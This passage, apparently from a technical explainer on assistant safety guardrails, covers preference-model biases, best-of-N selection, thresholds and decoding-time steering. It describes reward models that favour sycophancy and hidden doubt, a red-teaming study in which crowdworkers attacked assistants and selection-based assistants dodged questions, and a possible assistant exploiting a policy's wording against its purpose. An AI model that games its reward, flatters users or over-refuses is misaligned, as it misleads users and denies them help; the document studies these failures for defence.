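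On CoSApien, a test of 200 prompts with unusual policies, the model reached an F1 score of 94.6 per cent, compared with 86.9 for the best other system, Google's ShieldGemma. Without the invented rules in training, the score was 81.5, so most of the gain comes from them. On DynaBench, whose policies are longer and more intricate, the model scored 75.8 per cent, slightly ahead of the untrained Llama model's 73.4. Its probabilities were also more reliable, which matters for anyone setting a threshold. On CoSApien, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.076, about half that of the next-best outside system.

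OSS-Safeguard and DynaGuard, two classifiers that also take a written policy and reason before they answer, did worse on these tests. The model also had the highest F1 on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of prompts for measuring over-refusal. But Jiang and colleagues had it judge each prompt with the word "Sure" in front, as if that were the answer, so these results are weak evidence of how well it judges real answers.

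When used as a reward in training, the model mainly made assistants more helpful. The researchers trained a small Mistral assistant under five policies, such as those of a film production company and a language-learning app, and multiplied safety by helpfulness to get a combined score. With online reinforcement learning, their model produced the best combined score under all five policies, but using the plain Llama model as the reward always produced a safer and less helpful assistant. Under the language-learning policy, the assistant trained with their model scored 0.83 for safety and 4.7 for helpfulness, compared with 0.93 and 3.0 for the one trained with plain Llama. They did not test whether an assistant could learn to exploit the reward by following the wording of a policy while defeating its purpose.

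### What preference models reward by accident

A preference model learns whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected answers in its data, including features that have little to do with quality. It may therefore fail to learn the intended criteria, even when they are clear.

**Length and style.** In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the content as similar as possible. They compared preference models' scores with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. The preference models favoured the wordier version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the list version in 89.5 per cent. People liked lists almost as much. Models and people disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, where the models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. The vagueness test used questions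 about language-processing research, but the same tendency in a helpfulness score would favour answer D in the cleaners example.

Developers have known for years that preference models favour long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models on pairs of answers to school maths problems. Each pair had a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, and much better when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the data against long answers, ranked the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was padded.

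**Confident style.** The same researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. This works against training for honesty, because an assistant earns less reward for admitting doubt than for hiding it.

**Agreement with the user.** Preference models can favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues tested this using only questions on which a model had given the correct answer its highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The rate was 31 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1, the RewardBench 2 leader, and 58 per cent for a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

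*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average scores that public preference models give to answers that agree with a user's misconception and answers that correct it. The researchers sampled 64 answers of each kind for each prompt. On a substantial share of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average, and this held across preference models of different designs. Optimising against such a score can increase the bias towards agreement.

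The result depends on what counts as agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues used opinions instead of facts and rewrote answers to flatter the user. Preference models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did. General-purpose language models used as judges favoured it in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A preference model may therefore favour flattery no more than its users do and still reward an assistant for confirming their factual errors.

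**Values from the base model.** A preference model also inherits tendencies from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading preference models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. When the same developer trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same comparisons, the Llama model ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma model ranked "Love" first.

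The researchers found the same split in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences. They also trained their own preference models, varying the source and amount of data, and describe the effect as surprisingly durable. The study used one-word answers, which are far from ordinary conversation, and did not measure whether the difference changes which answers a safety guardrail blocks. Still, two developers who use identical labels but different base models can end up with different standards.

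### Corrections and their limits

Some corrections change the training data. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time by counting words. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) made that shortcut useless by pairing prompts with answers taken from other prompts. In these pairs, an answer to the actual question is labelled better than an unrelated one, however long or well formatted, and two unrelated answers are labelled a tie. Accuracy on the first RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. An assistant trained on the corrected model's choices won 52.5 per cent of comparisons in a test that adjusts for length, up from 33.5 per cent. The method targets features that do not depend on the prompt, so there is no reason to expect the same gain for agreement with the user, which does.

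Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to show the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose for flattery, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models already favoured flattering answers less than people did and the extra examples widened that gap.

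A bias can also be removed after training. Fein and colleagues averaged the preference model's internal states for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction *p* that represents length. They scaled *p* to length 1 and removed that component from the internal state *z* before the scoring head computed the score:

*z*′ = *z* − (*p* · *z*) *p*

After the correction, length no longer affects the score if the model represents it along *p*. The correction reduced the biases for length and confident style, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the corrected models chose among 64 answers to each maths problem, they picked a correct one 62.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.1 per cent before the correction. The method failed for agreement with the user. Every change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement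 with right ones or had other drawbacks, which suggests that the models represent both kinds of agreement similarly.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports more success with sycophancy, but its target was a fixed flattering phrase, which is much simpler than an answer that adopts the user's mistake. The researchers planted the phrase in part of the training data and tested whether models had learned to rely on it. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when much of the data contained the phrase.

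Successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant against Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without answer options, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Preference models already penalise hedges, so dropping them was an easy way to shorten answers.

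This result comes from one assistant and one preference model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the usual checks would have missed it, because they test the corrected model on a fixed set of answers, not those an assistant produces under its influence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift from one bias to another. They recommend using the corrected model to train at least two different assistants or select their answers, then measuring the answers' length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as their correctness.

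## Choosing or withholding finished answers

Neither choosing among finished answers nor withholding them changes the assistant's parameters, so both methods work even with an assistant that the developer cannot retrain. The developer can also swap in a corrected preference model at any time.

### How best-of-N changes the answers

Best-of-*N* randomly samples *N* answers, so that they differ, and returns the one with the highest score. An answer is at most *N* times as likely to appear among *N* draws as in a single draw, so best-of-16 cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely to be returned.

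KL divergence measures more exactly how far the distribution of answers has moved. It is the average, over the answers that users now get, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. In best-of-*N*, if a share *u* of the assistant's possible answers score lower than a particular answer, that answer wins when the other *N* − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability *u*^(*N*−1). The answer could have come up in any of the *N* draws, so selection multiplies its probability by *N* · *u*^(*N*−1). At *N* = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

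The logarithm of this factor is log *N* + (*N* − 1) · log *u*. For the best of *N* draws, log *u* averages −1/*N*, so

KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

The formula assumes that no two draws tie. Ties make the true value lower, so the formula gives an upper bound. If an assistant always writes the same answer, for example, the true value is zero however many samples are drawn.

| *N* | KL divergence at most (nats) | Average rank of the chosen answer |
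|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th percentile |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94th |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97th |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98th |

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 1.84 nats means that a typical chosen answer is about six times as likely as it was before selection. Each doubling of *N* adds less than 0.7 nats and improves the rank less each time. A small KL divergence does not prove safety, because if the preference model wrongly gives its top score to a rare dangerous answer, best-of-16 makes that answer almost 16 times as common.

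Selection takes extra computation on every reply. Suppose that scoring an answer takes a tenth of the work of writing it. If writing one answer takes one unit of computation, best-of-16 uses 17.6 units per reply, compared with 1 for an assistant that has already learned from the same preference model in training. A training run that uses as much computation as writing 1.66 million answers would save that much after 100,000 replies. A popular chatbot reaches that number very quickly, but an internal tool at a small firm may never reach it. The 16 answers can be written in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait 16 times as long.

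### Anthropic's red-teaming experiment

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues tested this kind of selection by hiring 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an assistant to say harmful things in conversation, a practice known as red teaming. Each worker talked to a randomly assigned assistant without knowing which kind it was. The four kinds were a plain language model, one with a prompt of example conversations, the prompted model with best-of-16 selection, and one trained by reinforcement learning against the preference model. Each came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

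The workers made 38,961 attacks, including 3,981 on the assistants with selection. Nearly half the attacks targeted the largest prompted model, because the team needed those comparisons to train the preference model.

At each turn, the assistant with selection drew 16 answers, a preference model of the same size ranked them, and the worker saw the two least harmful. The worker picked the more harmful of the two, and the conversation continued from that answer. Workers attacking the other assistants also chose between two answers, so the comparison is fair. But the guardrail tested was slightly weaker than a true best-of-16, because the attacker could always take the second-best answer.

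After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, the assistants with selection were the hardest to attack at every size, but their advantage did not grow with size. The team also recorded the lowest score that the preference model gave to any of the assistant's replies in a conversation. By this measure, the trained assistants got harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they tied with the assistants with selection.

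The second measure is the weaker evidence because the same preference model had chosen the answers in one case and supplied the training reward in the other, so a high score partly reflects successful optimisation. The workers' own ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the workers' conversations with other assistants, their agreement with the original worker and with one another was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, but the main results held when the team corrected for this.

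The conditions also favoured selection, because the preference model was scoring text similar to its training data. It had been trained on attacks on the prompted assistant, and the 16 answers also came from prompted assistants. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant's answers less like that data.

Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that the assistants with selection tended to be harmless by dodging the question. This is consistent with Anthropic's harm data, which contained few good replies to harmful requests and so made an evasive answer the safest choice among the 16. The team did not measure how often these assistants also dodged harmless requests, so the experiment does not show how much over-refusal selection caused.

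Some attacks still worked. In one published example, the assistant using selection first went along with a harmful line of questions and began to object only as the conversation got worse. The score distributions for selection and training both have a long tail of harmful replies.

### Selecting on two scores at once

Evasive answers win when safety decides the ranking alone, so developers usually bring in a second score. DeepMind's Sparrow multiplied the two. Its preference score had no fixed zero, while its rule model gave a probability that an answer follows each rule, so the researchers first turned the preference score into something like a probability as well:

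*R*(*x*, *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*m* − *r*(*x*, *y*))) · (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *r* is the preference score, *m* is its average over a large sample of the baseline assistant's answers, and *qᵢ* is the probability that the answer follows rule *i*. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first factor is the chance that a person would prefer this answer to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

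For example, a popular answer might score 2 above the average and a plainer one 0.5 above it, giving first factors of 0.88 and 0.62. If there are three rules, the plainer answer might have a 0.95 chance of following each, while the popular answer has the same chance of following two of them but only a 0.2 chance of following the third. The plainer answer then wins, with a total of 0.59 to the popular answer's 0.50.

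With twenty rules, the result reverses. If the popular answer is still doubtful on one rule and matches the plainer one on the other nineteen, its geometric mean rises to 0.88 and its total to 0.77. The *n*th root keeps the rules from outweighing the preference score as their number grows, but it also reduces the effect of a single probable breach. A developer who regards some rules as absolute would have to remove them from the average and check them separately.

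DeepMind (2022) reports that participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time. They succeeded roughly three times as often against the original dialogue model. Sparrow combined selection with reinforcement learning, so selection accounts for only part of this improvement.

LaMDA, Google's assistant from the same year, used the two kinds of score in sequence, first filtering answers for safety and then ranking the rest for quality. An answer that fails the safety check is rejected, however high its quality. But the ranking ignores safety, so an answer that barely passes competes equally with a perfectly safe one, and an unsafe answer that the filter misses can still rank first.

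A weighted difference keeps safety in play throughout, and the difficulty is choosing the weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses a helpfulness score *r* and a cost *c*, which comes from a preference model trained to score more harmful answers higher. It then runs best-of-*N* on

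*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ · *c*(*x*, *y*)

The developer sets the highest average cost that is acceptable, and LARA looks for the λ that meets this limit with the least loss of helpfulness:

1. Sample several answers to each of a set of calibration prompts and score them all for helpfulness and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each answer the weight e^((*r* − λ*c*)/β), where β controls how strongly the scores may pull away from the original assistant. Work out the weighted average cost for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
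3. If the result is above the limit, try a larger λ, and if it is below, try a smaller one.

Step 3 works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. The search is quick because it reuses the same answers throughout.

In a simple example, there is one calibration prompt with two answers, and β = 1. The first answer has *r* = 3 and *c* = 2, and the second has *r* = 2 and *c* = −1. At λ = 0, the first answer gets 73 per cent of the weight and the average cost is 1.19. At λ = 1, it gets 12 per cent and the average cost is −0.64. If the limit on average cost is 0, the search ends at λ = 0.56, where the first answer has a third of the weight.

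Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts, each with 20 answers from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table shows the results when they tightened the limit and then selected the best of 20 answers. A lower cost means less harm.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
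| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The first limit doesn't reduce helpfulness, because choosing on helpfulness alone already meets it. As the limit nears −4.5, the weight on harm rises sharply, until one point of harm outweighs 17 points of helpfulness. At −5 no weight is large enough, because this assistant writes answers that harmless too rarely for selection to meet the limit.

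The numbers in the first column have no meaning outside this experiment. The cost model learned from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. The researchers chose a limit to suit each assistant, using −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model whose answers started with a higher cost.

Separate reward and cost models rated the answers to 1,024 test prompts. By their scores, LARA with best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and safety best among the methods that leave the assistant unchanged. Selecting on helpfulness alone produced highly harmful answers, and setting λ to 2 reduced helpfulness for little further safety. Safe RLHF, which applies the same kind of limit during training, did even better than LARA.

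A second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, is less encouraging. The ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed between no penalty, the calibrated penalty and the excessive one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models, which suggests that it was mostly rating general quality. That may be right, but the evaluation models come from the same research project as the data used to train LARA's own scorers, so the two sets of models could share blind spots. The study has no human ratings, which would help to decide between these explanations.

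LARA's limit also applies to the average cost, so a set of answers can meet it even if one answer has a very high cost, and that one answer matters most for a guardrail. For example, if 99 answers have a cost of −4.2 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −4.008, which meets the limit of −4.

### Why the best of N can still be bad

Best-of-*N* selection can't help when none of the sampled answers is acceptable. If each draw has a probability *p* of being acceptable, the chance that all *N* are unacceptable is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 16 draws, that chance is close to zero when *p* is 50 per cent, 44 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, and 85 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. Best-of-*N* still returns an answer when every draw is unacceptable, and that answer looks the same to the user as any other selected answer.

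More draws improve the odds that a good answer is in the pool, but on hard prompts they also give the preference model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every answer the assistant can write to some prompt is unacceptable, and the preference model wrongly scores 5 per cent of them above its threshold. An unacceptable answer then gets through 5 per cent of the time with a single draw, 56 per cent with the best of 16, and 81 per cent with the best of 32, because one error among the draws is enough.

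Rho and Lee prove a version of this for prompts to which the assistant rarely gives an acceptable answer. If the number of good answers in the pool stays the same, adding a bad one cannot reduce the chance of a false acceptance. The new answer either loses, which changes nothing, or wins because of an error in its score. On easier prompts, drawing more answers also brings in more good ones, which can outweigh this effect.

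An ordinary preference model's scores have no fixed zero at which to set a threshold for withholding answers. Pointwise training provides a zero but loses the comparisons between answers. Rho and Lee try to keep both the zero and the comparisons.

### Letting labellers reject everything

In Rho and Lee's scheme, a labeller sees one or more answers to a prompt and can either choose the best or reject them all, and the model learns from the rejections as well as the choices. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its makers removed those pairs before training.

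They adapt a model of choice from economics. Each answer has a value to the labeller, made up of its score plus random noise, and rejecting everything has a value too. The labeller takes whichever option is worth the most. If rejection has a score of 0, the chance that the labeller picks answer *i* out of *J* answers is

*P*(choose *i*) = e^(*Rᵢ*) / (1 + e^(*R*₁) + … + e^(*R_J*))

and the chance of rejecting them all is 1 divided by the same sum. The 1 in the sum stands for the rejection option, since e⁰ = 1. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual decision.

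If two answers score 1 and −1, the formula gives a 67 per cent chance of choosing the first, a 9 per cent chance of choosing the second and a 24 per cent chance of rejecting both. If they score −2 and −4, the chance of rejecting both rises to 87 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the two pairs alike, because the first answer leads by 2 in each.

The score is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose this answer rather than reject every answer. A score above 0 means that the answer is more likely than not to be acceptable when shown on its own. When there is only one answer, the formula reduces to the one for pointwise training.

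Labellers can apply different standards to different prompts. They may reject a factual answer for one mistake but forgive a similar slip in a poem. The score measures each answer against the standard for its own prompt, so a threshold of 0 can apply to every prompt.

The formula has a weakness when the answers are similar. Someone who has an even chance of rejecting an answer also has an even chance of rejecting two copies of it, but with two scores of 0, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of rejection. Training would lower both scores to −0.69 to fit the labels, making the answers look worse than they are. Rho and Lee accept the approximation for their purpose and say that tasks with closely related answers would need a richer model. Answers drawn from the same assistant are often closely related, so the problem could well arise in practice.

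### Thresholds and batches

A threshold of 0 gives equal weight to releasing an unacceptable answer and withholding an acceptable one. A developer who considers the first error 20 times as bad as the second should release an answer only if its odds of being acceptable are better than 20 to 1, which on this scale means a threshold of log 20, or about 3.

That calculation holds for one answer picked at random. The winner among 32 is the answer with the highest score, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the preference model overrates it. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the winner's score is inflated, so the threshold has to rise with *N*. Rho and Lee use the prompts that their assistant handles worst to calculate how much it should rise.

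They draw 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and count those that score above 0. A statistical test then picks out the hard prompts, where the true share of acceptable answers is probably below 5 per cent. At the strictness they chose, a prompt qualifies only if no more than one of its 150 answers scores above 0. They pool the scores of all answers to these prompts and write *F*(*t*) for the share that score *t* or lower. The threshold τ for *N* draws is the solution of

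*F*(τ)^*N* = *F*(0)

The left side is the chance that all *N* draws stay at or below the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single draw stays at or below 0. When the two are equal, 32 draws on a hard prompt are no more likely to produce a passing answer than a single draw with a threshold of 0.

Suppose 0.5 per cent of answers to hard prompts score above 0. With a fixed threshold of 0, at least one of 16 draws would pass 7.7 per cent of the time. To bring this back to 0.5 per cent, the threshold must rise to a score that only 0.03 per cent of answers exceed. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 draws, 0.38 for 8, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

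The calibration relies on the preference model's scores to identify hard prompts. If the model consistently gives high scores to bad answers on some topic, many of the 150 answers will score above 0 and the prompts won't count as hard. The thresholds therefore protect against scattered errors but not systematic ones. Having people label a sample of the calibration answers would reveal the systematic errors.

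The last part of the method saves computation by drawing the answers in batches. With a budget of 32 and a batch size of 16, it works like this:

1. Draw 16 answers and find the highest score.
2. If it is above 0.60, return that answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, draw 16 more and find the highest score among all 32.
4. If it is above 0.75, return that answer. If not, withhold everything and use the fallback.

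Oddly, the system therefore releases an answer scoring 0.65 if it arrives in the first batch but withholds it if it arrives in the second. Difficult prompts also use the most compute, because the system uses its whole sampling budget before it stops trying.

### The film-review test

Rho and Lee tested this in a small simulation that did not involve human labellers or safety. The assistant was a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which continued the opening words of film reviews. A continuation counted as acceptable if an existing sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. The same classifier stood in for the labellers. Rho and Lee added random noise to its ratings, then used them to choose one of two continuations or reject both. The preference model learned from 10,000 such choices.

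In ordinary best-of-*N*, false acceptances rose from 104 at *N* = 1 to 210 at *N* = 32, even though the average quality of the chosen texts improved. The batched method with rising thresholds reduced them to 63. Rho and Lee report testing 1,000 prompts, but their detailed counts add up to 2,000, so the proportions are more reliable than the rates per prompt.

| Method, up to 32 draws | Acceptable, passed | Unacceptable, passed | Acceptable, withheld | Unacceptable, withheld |
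|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches of 16, rising thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

The guardrail in the second row prevented 147 false acceptances but withheld 474 more acceptable texts than the first method, or about three for each false acceptance prevented. The share of acceptable texts that passed fell from 95 to 66 per cent, and 44 per cent of all cases ended without an answer. The guardrail is worthwhile only if the developer thinks a false acceptance is more than three times as bad as a needless fallback. That may be an easy decision for medical advice but clearly isn't for film reviews.

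The third row shows the same batches with the threshold left at 0, a version Rho and Lee intend for speed. It cut the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds and let through slightly more unacceptable texts than best-of-32. The protection in the second row therefore comes from the higher thresholds, since drawing in batches only saves time.

The simulation favoured the method in one respect, because Rho and Lee added exactly the type of noise that their choice formula assumes. Real labellers get tired, misread answers and disagree for reasons the formula doesn't describe. The test supports the claim that false acceptances can grow with *N* and that higher thresholds reduce them, but it doesn't show how large either effect would be for harmful answers from a modern assistant.

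### What the user gets instead

How useful a threshold is depends on the fallback used when an answer is withheld. Rho and Lee give the example of a customer-service chatbot that hands a query to a human agent when none of its answers is good enough, but in their experiment they only counted the withheld texts. Developers have to choose a fallback based on what each option costs and how it can fail.

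| Fallback | What the user gets | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A fixed message, written in advance | Almost none | Over-refusal when the request was harmless |
| Safer rewrite | A new answer without the dangerous part | At least one more answer and one more check | The rewrite keeps the danger in milder words |
| Human | A reply from a trained person | Staff time and a wait | Too many cases for the staff available |

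**Refusal.** A fixed message is the only fallback that a developer can check completely beforehand. It can contain more than an apology. For questions about household chemicals, it could include a standard warning and a poison helpline number, which would give the worried parent in the earlier example most of what answer A offered. But people can still resend a refused request. If a hard prompt has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false acceptance each time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one. The thresholds in Rho and Lee's method account for the number of draws within one reply but not for repeated attempts, so the developer would also have to limit those.

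**Rewriting.** The system can return the best withheld answer to the assistant with an instruction to remove whatever made it unsafe. This can work when sampling more answers would not, because the instruction changes which answers the assistant is likely to write. An assistant that writes an acceptable answer 1 per cent of the time may do so far more often when told to fix a specific fault. The rewrite must pass the same threshold as any other answer, and each further attempt gives the preference model another chance to misjudge an answer. A safety score alone would favour a rewrite that removes everything useful, so the rewrite should also have to meet a minimum helpfulness score.

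Unlike the other two fallbacks, a staff member can ask what the user needs and take responsibility for the reply. Handing over to staff suits complaints, medical questions and people in distress, but it makes little sense for requests for weapon instructions, which the assistant should decline. It also works only if few cases reach the staff. A guardrail that withheld 44 per cent of replies, as in the film-review test, would overwhelm a support team, and on a large service even a low rate of false alarms would send staff many cases.

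Separate scores for safety and helpfulness can guide the choice. If all the sampled answers are safe but unhelpful, the assistant probably can't do the task, but a person might be able to. If they are helpful but unsafe, the next step depends on whether the danger lies in the request or only in the answers. A safety classifier run on the user's message can help distinguish the two. A harmful request calls for a refusal, while rewriting is best suited to careless answers to a harmless request.

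## Steering an answer while it is being written

Best-of-*N* and thresholds need complete answers. Steering works on the next few words, so that the model writes fewer bad answers.

### The rule for a single token

Before writing each token, the assistant gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. A guardrail could simply search for the text with the highest score, but *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can lead to unnatural text that the assistant would almost never write and the scorer happens to overrate. Most methods therefore look for a compromise between a high average score and a small KL divergence from the assistant's own answers. They maximise

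average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL

where a smaller β allows stronger steering. The solution multiplies the probability of each whole answer by e^(*r*/β), the same kind of weight that LARA gives to its calibration answers. But the new probabilities have to add up to 1, which means summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts that are only ten tokens long.

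The usual way round this, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, explain, is to solve the problem for one token at a time. Let π(*a*) be the assistant's probability for token *a*, and let *V*(*a*) be the expected final score if the assistant adds *a* and then finishes the answer without steering. The new probabilities π′ should maximise

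Σ π′(*a*) · *V*(*a*) − β · Σ π′(*a*) · log(π′(*a*)/π(*a*))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another makes no difference, so *V*(*a*) − β · log(π′(*a*)/π(*a*)) has the same value for every token. Solving for π′ gives

π′(*a*) = π(*a*) · e^(*V*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the numerators over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user asks about two cleaning products, and the answer so far is "With these two products, you should". The table shows three possible next tokens, with invented numbers.

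| Next token | Assistant's probability | Expected safety score | e^(*V*/β) at β = 0.5 | New probability at β = 0.5 | New probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 30% | 0.95 | 6.69 | 58.5% | 94.8% |
| always | 20% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 23.7% | 5.2% |
| start | 50% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 17.8% | 0.03% |

At β = 0.5, the average expected score rises from 0.48 to 0.74, but the riskiest token comes up about once in six draws. At β = 0.1, it almost never comes up.

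Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies every numerator by the same amount, which *Z* cancels. The rule therefore works even though scores trained on comparisons have no fixed zero. However, it requires a reliable *V*, which an ordinary preference model does not provide.

### Why half an answer is hard to score

The Bradley–Terry loss compares finished answers, so training never tests the scores of partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained this way may give partial answers arbitrary scores and still fit its training data perfectly. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that, in practice, a reward model also responds to how well-formed a text is, so a good answer cut off mid-word can score below a worse one that ends on a complete word.

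In practice, the score for a partial answer gives some indication of the score for the finished one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) cut answers to 50 prompts into blocks of equal length and compared an ordinary reward model's score for each partial answer with its score for the finished answer. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Some of that rise is inevitable, because a longer beginning contains more of the finished answer. The score was least predictive after the first block, when a change of direction can affect most of the text.

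### Three remedies

The most direct solution is to train a value function, a model that predicts *V*, the probability that an answer with a given beginning will turn out safe. If the assistant finishes the same beginning 20 times and 15 of the results are safe, the value of that beginning is about 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution to a reasoning problem in the same way, as the probability that the final answer will be correct. Sampling many endings for every beginning takes a lot of compute, so a common shortcut is to sample one answer and label each of its beginnings with its final result. Two answers that share a beginning may give it opposite labels, and the model learns the average, which is what *V* should be.

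The idea is older than today's assistants. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) used a scorer for partial texts to adjust the probability of each token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trained a similar scorer, derived the token rule from the KL compromise and also applied the scorer to longer stretches of text. ARGS (2024), which can use an off-the-shelf preference model, adds a weighted score to the probability of each of the assistant's most likely tokens and always picks the token with the highest total. In the example above, it picks "start" with a weight of 0.2 (0.52 against 0.49 for "never") but "never" with a weight of 1.

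A value function is specific to one assistant because it predicts how that assistant would finish a partly written answer. An updated assistant may finish the same opening differently, so the developer has to check the predictions again.

**A token-level reward model.** This is a second language model whose own token probabilities serve as the reward. *TARo* (2026) describes the version introduced by a method called GenARM, which defines the score of an answer as

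*r*(*x*, *y*) = log π<sub>r</sub>(*y*₁) + log π<sub>r</sub>(*y*₂) + … + log π<sub>r</sub>(*y*ₜ)

where π<sub>r</sub> is the reward model's probability for each token, given the prompt and the text before it. Training still uses comparisons between whole answers, but it now has to express each preference through individual tokens. In *ProSocialAlign* by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), the next token's probability is then proportional to

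π(*a*) · π<sub>r</sub>(*a*)^(1/β)

If the reward model gives "never", "always" and "start" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1, the new probabilities are 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. The reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, whereas a value function has to score each candidate separately. Banerjee and colleagues trained a single such reward model on five qualities, including empathy and truthfulness, and the user can change their relative weights for each answer. *LLMdoctor* (2026) collects its training signal without separate reward models, by having the same language model behave in contrasting ways and measuring which tokens' probabilities change most.

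**Scoring blocks.** The assistant can also write several short continuations, keep the one with the highest score and carry on from there. Blocks that end at a sentence boundary avoid broken words and give the scorer more to judge. Very long blocks turn the method into best-of-*N*. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts, using the lowest of several reward scores. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens beat choosing among 16 whole answers of 256 tokens. Because the comparison used reward scores instead of human ratings, it shows that blocks raise scores efficiently, but not that they make answers safer.

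### Value-filtered decoding

The exponential rule changes the probabilities at almost every step, even when the answer was going to be safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues argue that this puts the assistant's style, coherence and helpfulness at risk for no benefit. Their alternative, published in May 2026, leaves the probabilities alone unless a token's value falls below a threshold *c*:

1. Draw a token from the assistant as usual and estimate the value of the answer with that token added.
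2. If the value is at least *c*, keep the token.
3. Otherwise draw up to 39 more and keep the first that passes.
4. If none passes, use the one with the highest value.

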